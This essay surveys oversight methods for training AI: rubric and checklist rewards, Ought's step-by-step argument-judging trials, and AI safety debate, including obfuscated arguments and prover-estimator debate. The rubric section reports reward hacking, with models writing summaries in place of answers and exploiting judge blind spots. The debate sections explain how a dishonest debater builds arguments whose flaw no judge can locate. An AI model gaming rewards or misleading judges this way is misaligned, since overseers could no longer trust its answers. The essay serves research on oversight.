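In both projects, people judged the answers and reward models learned to imitate their judgments. By 2025, some researchers were using models to both write and apply the criteria. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but not whether medical advice is complete or well explained. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on questions that a program can't check. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they can also penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

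Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had one model write a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the answers. They tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The second did best overall, so the criteria were useful even when the judge didn't score them separately.

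They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
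| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, but only with a reference answer, which can contain much of the necessary expertise. Without one, they did only 0.3 points better than an overall score that used the reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which may favour models trained with rubrics. None of the alternatives used a reward model trained on human preferences, so these results don't show that training with rubrics is better than training with preferences.

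Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did make that comparison. A model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests and scored answers on each item, with small programs to check exact requirements such as the number of commas. They compared this method with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same model giving one overall score. The next table shows results from two tests of whether a model follows detailed instructions.

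| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same judge, with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Splitting the judgment clearly helped the judge here, though the programs may account for some of the gain. Training with checklists was only slightly better than training with ArmoRM on InFoBench, and it was much worse than training with Skywork on AlpacaEval, which uses more ordinary requests. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Checklists seem most useful when a request has several explicit requirements, while an overall preference may capture more of what people like about an ordinary answer.

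People made fewer of the individual judgments in the later projects:

| | Who chose the criteria | Who judged the answers | Who set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues | Researchers | Raters, then a rule model | Researchers |
| Wu and colleagues | Researchers | Annotators, then reward models | Researchers |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Mostly a model | A model | Researchers or the judging model |
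| Viswanathan and colleagues | A model, plus one criterion from the researchers | A model and programs | Mostly a model |

People still write many of the reference answers and the rubrics used to test the finished models. Some projects also keep experts involved in the training criteria, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) do in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

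### High scores for poor answers

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. If someone asks for a letter that requests a refund and mentions a delivery date, a summary of such a letter might pass both checks without being a letter. The researchers responded by adding a fairly holistic requirement to the specific ones on every checklist: the response must address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and suit the context. They gave this requirement the highest possible weight.

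Sparrow's list of rules had gaps too. When raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm no specific rule covered. Some faults are also visible only across many answers. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists. In one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning.

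Better judges don't solve this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after training. Strong language-model judges preferred the trained version when they used the rubric, but the original when they compared answers without it. The rubric rewarded answers for covering more points but did less to penalise wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material. Human judges might have chosen differently, but the pattern resembles the padding that Wu and colleagues' weights encouraged.

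A model can also learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers and counting the criteria that only the training judge accepts. It proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses programs where possible and shows the judge only the context needed for each criterion. Limiting the context removes some shortcuts, but it could hide a fault that depends on the rest of the answer.

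Another approach changes how the scores for separate criteria are combined. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is dangerous. An answer that recommends all 780 could still meet the criteria for using the formula and the patient's data. Those two criteria are worth 1.7 of the 5.3 points in their weighted sum, or 32% of the reward.

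*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes putting criteria that must all hold into one group. If the formula and the safe dose formed one group, the dangerous answer would get no points for the formula and its reward would fall to 13%. A good answer would then lose more points from one mistaken verdict, as it would with a gate.

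## Judging arguments when each person sees one step

Sparrow's raters applied one rule at a time, but they could read the whole conversation. A more ambitious kind of splitting shows each person only the part they are judging. Factored cognition is the idea that people can do complex thinking together even if each of them sees only a small piece and doesn't know the wider problem. If it works, ordinary people could check an expert's long argument even if none of them could follow all of it.

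The nonprofit research organisation Ought ran experiments on this idea with human participants. In a July update, Ought (2018) asked whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the work among individuals "who don't know the big picture". In December, Ought (2018) added that the pieces of work should be mostly free of context. Ought was interested in this approach because of a problem in training AI. Developers can train a model on tasks with a clear measure of success, but there is no such measure for questions like which climate policy would work, and the person asking may be unable to judge the answer. Checking the answer in small steps could provide the missing feedback.

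In its best-documented test, from January 2020, Ought had people judge claims about film reviews one step at a time. The judges spotted some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

### From splitting the task to splitting the evaluation

At first, Ought's participants split the task itself. One of Ought's example questions is how many cells an adult frog has. One person can estimate the volume of the frog, another the volume of a cell, and a third can divide the first figure by the second.

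In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that if an expert or a model can already produce good answers, people only need a way to judge them, which is often easier than solving the problem, as with a completed Sudoku. Another reason was that splitting any interesting task had required enormous numbers of subtasks. Finally, an evaluation provides a score for training a model, whereas a human demonstration gives the model something to copy but no way to score an attempt that differs from it.

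The first evaluation experiments used a game about album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. Two experts who had read a review answered a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. One answered honestly and the other tried to mislead, but neither could misquote the review. A judge then chose between their answers. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, but could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between the experts' replies, and this continued until a judge chose without asking anything.

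Ought reported that more than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. Even so, many games grew too large to finish. If every judge asks all six questions, there are 6 subquestions at the first level, 36 at the second and 216 at the third. In one game, which reached 42 subquestions, 22 people worked for over two months without settling the original question. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts explored only one branch and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This keeps games short, but it probably works only if the honest expert picks the branch that contains the fault.

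Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of their strategies suited the rules of this particular game, and even skilled judges made avoidable mistakes. Ought decided to design the strategies itself, assign several people to each step, and start with very small arguments. One strategy from the game had the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone checked it. The January experiment followed much the same plan.

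Ought had built a web app, Mosaic, for splitting tasks. By October 2019 it was developing Mosaic2, which would let a team specify how participants should interact and run several kinds of experiment without building a new app for each. The two engineers supporting both versions also built the infrastructure for the January experiment, though the experiment may not have run on Mosaic2. Their work included algorithms for matching participants to tasks. Matching matters more here than in ordinary annotation because a judge who receives two steps of the same argument knows more than they are supposed to.

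### How the film-review experiment worked

Ought described the January experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false.

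The expert then built a claim tree to support the root claim, whether or not that claim was true. The tree had subclaims under the root claim and quotes from the review under the subclaims. A second expert read the review and added rebuttal quotes meant to show that a step lacked support or that a quote was out of context.

Judges saw the claims in one of three forms. At depth 0, they saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, each judge saw one step of the full tree. Judges never saw the review. They gave a credence, a probability from 0% to 100%, and explained it in writing.

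This differs from debate, a related proposal in which the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

### One tree, step by step

In one tree, the root claim was roughly that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The claim was false. The reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but only because they admired its artistic treatment of history.

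The tree had four subclaims and therefore five steps, each judged by at least four people. People judging the first step saw the root claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true, assuming that all the subclaims were. People judging one of the other steps saw one subclaim with its supporting and rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true, given those quotes. The subclaims below are Ought's, slightly shortened, and the credences are invented.

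| Step | Four judges' credences | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root claim, assuming all four subclaims | 20, 70, 80, 90 | 57.5 | 21.5 |
| The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history | 60, 65, 80, 85 | 63.8 | 60.2 |
| The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism | 50, 70, 75, 90 | 65.0 | 50.6 |
| The reviewer describes its politically charged reception | 70, 80, 85, 95 | 77.5 | 70.3 |
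| The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban | 65, 85, 90, 95 | 80.0 | 65.6 |

Ought pooled the credences for each step by taking a percentile. With four judges, the 25th percentile is three quarters of the way from the lowest credence to the second lowest. For the first step, that is 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5. A step passed if its pooled credence was above a chosen threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, the root claim counted as true only if every step passed.

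With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, all five steps pass and the false claim is accepted. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, the one doubtful judge brings the first step down to 21.5% and the claim is rejected. Nobody judged the whole tree, so a discursive dilemma could also go unnoticed.

The pass mark discards information about how doubtful each step is. Five steps that are each 60% likely to hold all clear a pass mark of 50%, but if they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

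### Results at each depth

Ought built 51 trees and analyzed only the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in total.

Ought considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one, so it cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true. Recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. For each depth, Ought chose the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.80.

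| | Depth 0: claim only | Depth 1: claim and quotes | Depth 2: subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Average steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
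| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of 49, so Ought seems to have included two trees at those depths that it left out at depth 2. Dropping one true and one false claim from the depth-1 results would give an accuracy between 0.63 and 0.67, depending on whether the verdicts on those two claims were correct.

The experiment did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. Verdicts were correct for 34 of 49 trees at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1. Even a clear gain at depth 2 would have been hard to attribute to the added steps, because some depth-2 judges had more text to read. They had up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges had 200 of each, though part of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information.

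A more basic gap is that no group judged the whole tree or the whole review. The experiment compares split evidence only with no evidence, so we can't tell whether, or by how much, seeing only one step made the judges less accurate.

### Settings fitted after the fact

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they would on new trees. For example, judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right for only 20 of the 51 trees. Yet the chosen percentiles and thresholds give them perfect precision, because only two claims were accepted and both happened to be true.

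The depth-2 precision is fragile as well. If one more false claim had been accepted, it would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.83. Ought also published three other settings for depth 2:

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so the last setting is hardly better than not asking anyone.

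The settings that worked best use the 1st percentile, which is almost the same as taking the lowest credence. This effectively extends the weakest-link rule from steps to people and gives every judge a veto. An average tree had about 32 judgments. If the judgments are independent, only about 2.7% of those on true claims need to be low enough to reject the tree for recall to fall to 42%. Steps with more judges are also harder to pass, and the number of judges varied from step to step.

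The weakest step in each tree gives the best evidence that judges noticed a real difference between true and false claims. Using the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. A gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though that figure overstates the evidence if Ought chose the cut-off after seeing the data. The other 16 false claims had no step below 25%.

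Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Average credence was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. The experts also thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did. Some true claims got high credences from everyone, but no false claim got such consistently low ones. Ought suspected the task wasn't clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

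### Quotes that the rest of the review cancels

Ought studied the mistakes using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 12 rejected true claims and nine accepted false claims, although its published rates for this setting fit eight accepted false claims.

Some quotes strongly support a claim only because the judge hasn't seen the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is fairly clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them has graduated from college.

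If S is the claim, q the quote and t the full review, Ought describes the pattern as

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A probability of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the rest of the review has to reduce the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose each relevant remark elsewhere in the review halves the odds. One remark then lowers the probability from 60% to 43%, two lower it to 27%, and it takes four to get below 10%. A 200-character rebuttal may have room for only one or two such remarks. In some trees, a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

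This is a clear case of interaction. The judge gave a sensible answer based on the quotes, but it is wrong given the review, so adding more judges who see the same quotes wouldn't help.

### Missing evidence

The argument for the false claim about the film banned in China failed for a different reason. Its four subclaims establish that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad to see the political statement in particular spread. The judges overlooked this gap.

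The second expert couldn't point it out either, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review, and no quote can show that the review never says something. Such overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. Steps that were too complex also contributed to eight, and the two problems occurred together in seven trees.

Ought's trees had a separate step for the link between the subclaims and the root claim, which the two-part split of the sentence about the minister lacked. Judges still missed the faulty inference. To catch it, they had to notice that "the film" in a subclaim had become "the film's political statement" in the root claim.

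### Meaning spread over a paragraph

True claims often failed because the evidence was indirect. A critic can make clear that a film is good without calling it good. In one of Ought's examples, a paragraph from a review describes a decent woman named Ruth putting up with a series of unpleasant encounters: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive.

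An expert who must support "the reviewer likes the film" with a few short quotes from such a passage will produce a weak tree even though the claim is true. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 false rejections. These quotes look weaker alone than in context, while the high-school quotes looked stronger, so raising or lowering the threshold can't correct for both.

The experts also made mistakes in writing the claims, choosing subclaims or selecting quotes, and these contributed to eight of the 12 false rejections. Five of those 12 root claims were ambiguous, and three of the nine "false" claims that judges accepted were not necessarily false. So as many as eight of the 21 errors may be due to doubtful labels rather than poor judgments.

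### Repairs that nobody had tested

Ought proposed a remedy for each of these problems, but had tested none of them:

- Let rebuttals be claims in their own right, with supporting quotes and rebuttals of their own. The second expert could then write that none of the subclaims mentions the political statement.
- Make individual steps simpler, which requires larger trees.
- Add depth where the evidence is indirect.
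- Have several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.
- Train judges and give them more feedback, including on figurative language.

Allowing claims as rebuttals seems the most promising change, because it removes a restriction that made one kind of error impossible to point out. It could also weaken the link to the text, because an expert who can't misquote a review can still easily describe it misleadingly.

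Larger trees are a riskier remedy because errors accumulate across steps. If the steps pass or fail independently, a recall of 42% over an average of 4.2 steps means that each step in a true claim's tree passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, only about 13% of true claims would pass all ten steps of a larger tree. To keep recall at 42%, each of the ten steps would have to pass about 92% of the time. Simpler steps might achieve this, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they would.

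A repeat would also need a fairer set of claims. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote its tree, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. These experts knew what Ought hoped to find. Some judges evaluated more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who reported having seen too much. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment.

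### Do small human trials say anything about large trees?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole approach in a deliberately one-sided critique that he said was harsher than his considered view. He argued that people are bad at dividing intellectual work into independent pieces, as anyone who has worked in a sizeable company should know. A business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows contract law usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. Supervising advanced AI this way would require people to split nearly every difficult problem and its subproblems, so one part they can't split could ruin the result.

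Wentworth also worried that someone near the bottom of a tree could return a wrong answer that the people above pass on because it is persuasive. In a very large tree, the answers that reach the top could then be the most persuasive of a huge number, even if everyone is honest.

He cited an earlier relay experiment to which Ought had contributed. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to the next person. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. One problem went through 41 people, and the code still had a mistake in one line at the end.

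The relay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the players were inexperienced, only 25 of the problems had more than five people working on them, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. It also tested splitting the task, an approach Ought had abandoned by the time of the film reviews. The surviving bug is more relevant to evaluation, because finding it required understanding more of the program than a person could in ten minutes.

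Other researchers replied that companies and small trials are poor models of the intended system. They argued that copies of one AI model might share a goal, unlike employees, who have their own interests. They added that developers would need to train a model only once, while a company has to train every employee in a new procedure. Wentworth accepted the point about training but thought it made testing elaborate procedures on people a high priority. He also answered that small startups still have plenty of trouble coordinating even when all their staff want the same thing.

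The reply about size depends on how developers would build the system. They would form a team from copies of a model, train the model to imitate the team's output, and repeat with the improved model. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, workers. Such a tree could use strategies unavailable to a group of 20 people, including something close to brute-force search. On this view, the approach could work even if no human trial succeeds at a hard task. Ought had also chosen tasks so difficult that failure would not rule the idea out, though success would have been informative.

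Wentworth objected that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any failed idea by supposing that it behaves differently at an enormous scale. This objection is partly fair. If no small result can count against large trees, supporters need other evidence for them, such as steady improvement as trees grow from one level to five. Ought looked for an early sign of this by comparing depths 1 and 2 and found none, although those depths may be too close together to show a difference.

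Some of the failures in the film reviews also depend more on the size of the tree than others. A larger tree could collect the scattered remarks about the activists' ages or the scenes that make up Ruth's story, but it would not fix a rebuttal format that can't express an absence. It also wouldn't help much if judges kept disagreeing about single steps, since every tree depends on those judgments.

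### From human judges to Elicit

Ought hoped that people would eventually spot-check experts' arguments about whole collections of books, using trees at least five levels deep. Instead, it worked on forecasting and then built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them.

Ought, a ten-person organisation, called itself an applied AI lab in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. It described Elicit as based on supervising how a system reasons, not only its results. This approach kept the idea that someone should be able to check the steps behind an answer, but models now carried out those steps. Unlike the judges of the film reviews, a researcher using Elicit can also open the source whenever a quote looks doubtful.

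## Debates in which no single step shows the error

Ought's judges had to rule on every step of a claim tree, so one careless verdict could change the result. In a debate, the judge may need to rule on only one step, because the opponent chooses which step to dispute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

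Debate works only if the opponent can find the mistake. When OpenAI tested debate with people, dishonest debaters could build arguments that both sides knew were wrong, even though neither could point to a faulty step.

### When one ruling settles the question

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge checks it.

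That check settles the whole dispute because a wrong total means some count below it is also wrong, Bob can always find that count, and the judge can rule reliably on a single number. If all of Alice's counts were correct, Bob would have no false count to challenge. A ruling in her favour is therefore evidence for the full count, even though the judge looked at almost none of it.

Ordinary questions are less clear-cut. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If neither can add anything that would change the judge's mind, the judge can decide based on the passport without having to compare beaches or weather.

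However, a ruling on the passport question settles where to go only if both debaters picked their strongest points. If Alice overlooked a better objection to Bali, the ruling is poor evidence about the destination. Irving and colleagues hope training will produce debaters who don't overlook such points. They also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say needs testing in each setting.

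### OpenAI's trials with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debates with people standing in for the AI systems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup*). The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one problem, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

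At first the debaters wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team worried that these workers rushed. But even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate didn't reliably find the right answer. The team concluded that the format was the problem and began revising the rules, testing each version mostly among themselves and with contractors.

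Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list the later changes. These are the main ones:

| What went wrong | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round ends with the choice of one claim and one objection to it. The next round is only about that pair, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| A vague term changed its meaning depending on which claim the opponent challenged | A debater can cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent, which doesn't know what happened later |
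| Every claim was true, but together they misled | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims best support, and debaters can dispute that too |
| A debater kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing where to go next costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Overconfident probabilities won too often | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |

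Narrowing the dispute stopped some evasion but made ambiguity worse, because a short claim is separated from the text that explained it. In one argument, the air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it also includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack.

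Cross-examination makes a debater commit to one meaning of an ambiguous term. With an AI debater, a copy saved when it wrote the claim could answer the opponent's questions. People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point. If the teammate says the iceberg includes the air, the opponent can attack the first claim, and if not, the second.

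The last rule in the table addresses a problem with counting wins. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, a debater who puts it at 99.99% looks better than an honest one 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the exaggerating debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, over the honest one when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't. On average, exaggerating lowers the debater's score by about 0.09 points.

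The team also changed how it chose judges. Workers from Positly, another recruitment service, had often been inattentive, so it accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who found the physics hard.

The team tested its rules by looking for dishonest strategies that beat them, not by comparing accuracy statistically, so we learn more from these trials about how debates fail than how often.

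### An error that nobody can locate

None of these rules helps if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. In one 2019 debate, Barnes played both sides. She was sure that, without friction, water had to squirt equally far from two pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, seemed to show that one jet would go farther, and she couldn't find the flaw in it.

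Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A few false steps make a long argument invalid, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A simple example uses a very large number that quick tests have shown is not prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a dividing point and claims that the number has no prime factor below that point and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would need to find a factor to know which, and nobody has a practical way to do that for numbers this large.

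A dishonest debater can also build such an argument on purpose. To defend a false claim F, they pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert two things: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. In formal logic, exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then split each assertion the same way. After five rounds there are 32 steps, of which one is false, and each looks about 97% likely to be true.

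### One flaw in twenty steps

If an argument has 20 steps and exactly one is flawed, with each equally likely to be the flawed one, then each step has a 95% chance of being sound, but the chance that all 20 are sound is zero. If the steps had independent 95% chances, the chance that all 20 were sound would be about 36%. A judge therefore can't use the separate probabilities alone to decide whether to accept the conclusion. The debater also has to say how the doubts about different steps are connected.

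If the honest debater picks a step at random and the judge always rules correctly, the judge finds the flaw 5% of the time, and otherwise the false argument stands. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve these odds, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw each time.

The judge also can't easily tell this argument from an honest one with 20 sound steps. In both, one side says the argument holds, and the other says there is a flaw somewhere but doesn't know where. If the judge starts by thinking the two cases equally likely, finding one step sound raises the probability of the honest case from 50% to 51%. Ten sound steps raise it to 67%, and it takes 19 to reach 95%. A judge could check all 20 steps, but an argument with a million steps would need almost as thorough a check, which debate was meant to avoid.

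In an obfuscated argument, the judge can have all the context for a step, rule on it correctly and still accept a false conclusion, because the flaw is in another step. This differs from ordinary judge error, where the judge overlooks a flaw in the step they are reading and a more careful judge or a majority of several could catch it. It also differs from missing context, where the right verdict on a step changes once the judge reads more, as with Ought's quotes about the supposed high-school activists.

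An honest debater might reply that the argument is suspicious as a whole. This could work in the large-number example, since a judge may accept that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that they exist. It is less likely to work when the debater's suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems, because a layperson can't check that intuition.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Their honest arguments were long too, and two had around 30 claims even with less than half of the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities was about 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. The evidence is limited, though, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the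 dishonest arguments, the researchers said they hadn't tested this systematically.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out their whole arguments, but then they could debate only arguments short enough to write out. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) still narrow the debate to smaller claims, but Bob, the opponent, only has to give sensible probabilities for those claims instead of finding the flaw.

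Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims, so he can express a belief such as "exactly one of these is false". Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the parts of that sub-claim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

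In the last round, Alice gains the gap between the human verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability if she named the right direction, and loses that amount if she didn't. Bob loses whatever she gains. In earlier rounds, Bob's probability for a sub-claim is compared with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts, so he is also penalized for being inconsistent.

Suppose Alice's argument has one flaw in 20 steps, and neither she nor Bob knows where it is. Bob gives each step a 95% chance of being true, but says that exactly one is false and that the conclusion is therefore false too. If Alice bets that 95% is too low for some step, she gains 0.05 when the step is sound and loses 0.95 when it is flawed. Because she doesn't know which step is flawed, her average gain is (19 × 0.05 − 0.95)/20 = 0.

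Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can expect at least a certain reward in this game, whatever Bob does, if she answers honestly, knows the right answer to every sub-claim and has a sufficiently stable way to split the argument. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, a Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average reward. That limit falls as she gives more wrong answers, and it holds even if her arguments are obfuscated. Therefore, if training gets both sides close to their best strategies, with Bob adapting to Alice, she will answer almost all questions correctly.

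The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular debate. It also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Constructing him as the proof does requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar.

### Conclusions that depend on tiny changes

The first result depends heavily on its stability requirement. Suppose Alice is honest, all 20 steps are sound, and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can give the same answer as before, that the conclusion is false and each step is 95% likely to be sound. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only five percentage points off on each step, so Alice can point to very little error in any single step.

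A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When ρ is small, small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the 20-step chain, a 1/20 probability of error in each step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 20.

By comparison, if eight out of 12 studies find a drug effective, two of the eight must be discredited to remove the majority. If every pair is equally likely to be discredited, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If Bob dishonestly denies that most studies find the drug effective, he has to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, which is a much larger error for Alice to catch.

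The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. As a result, an honest Alice can count on only 1/ρ^(d+1) of the largest reward, where d is the number of times the argument splits. With three splits, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 if ρ is 20. When ρ is 20, detecting the benefit of honesty during training would take an enormous number of debates.

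An argument that needs every one of many steps to be right therefore fails the condition for any usefully small ρ. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, and long causal chains are another. A bare majority also fails. If 51 of 100 studies support a drug, discrediting one is enough to change the conclusion, and ρ is 51. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the game rejects her answer even if it is true, because it provides no way to tell a sound but fragile argument from a faulty one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

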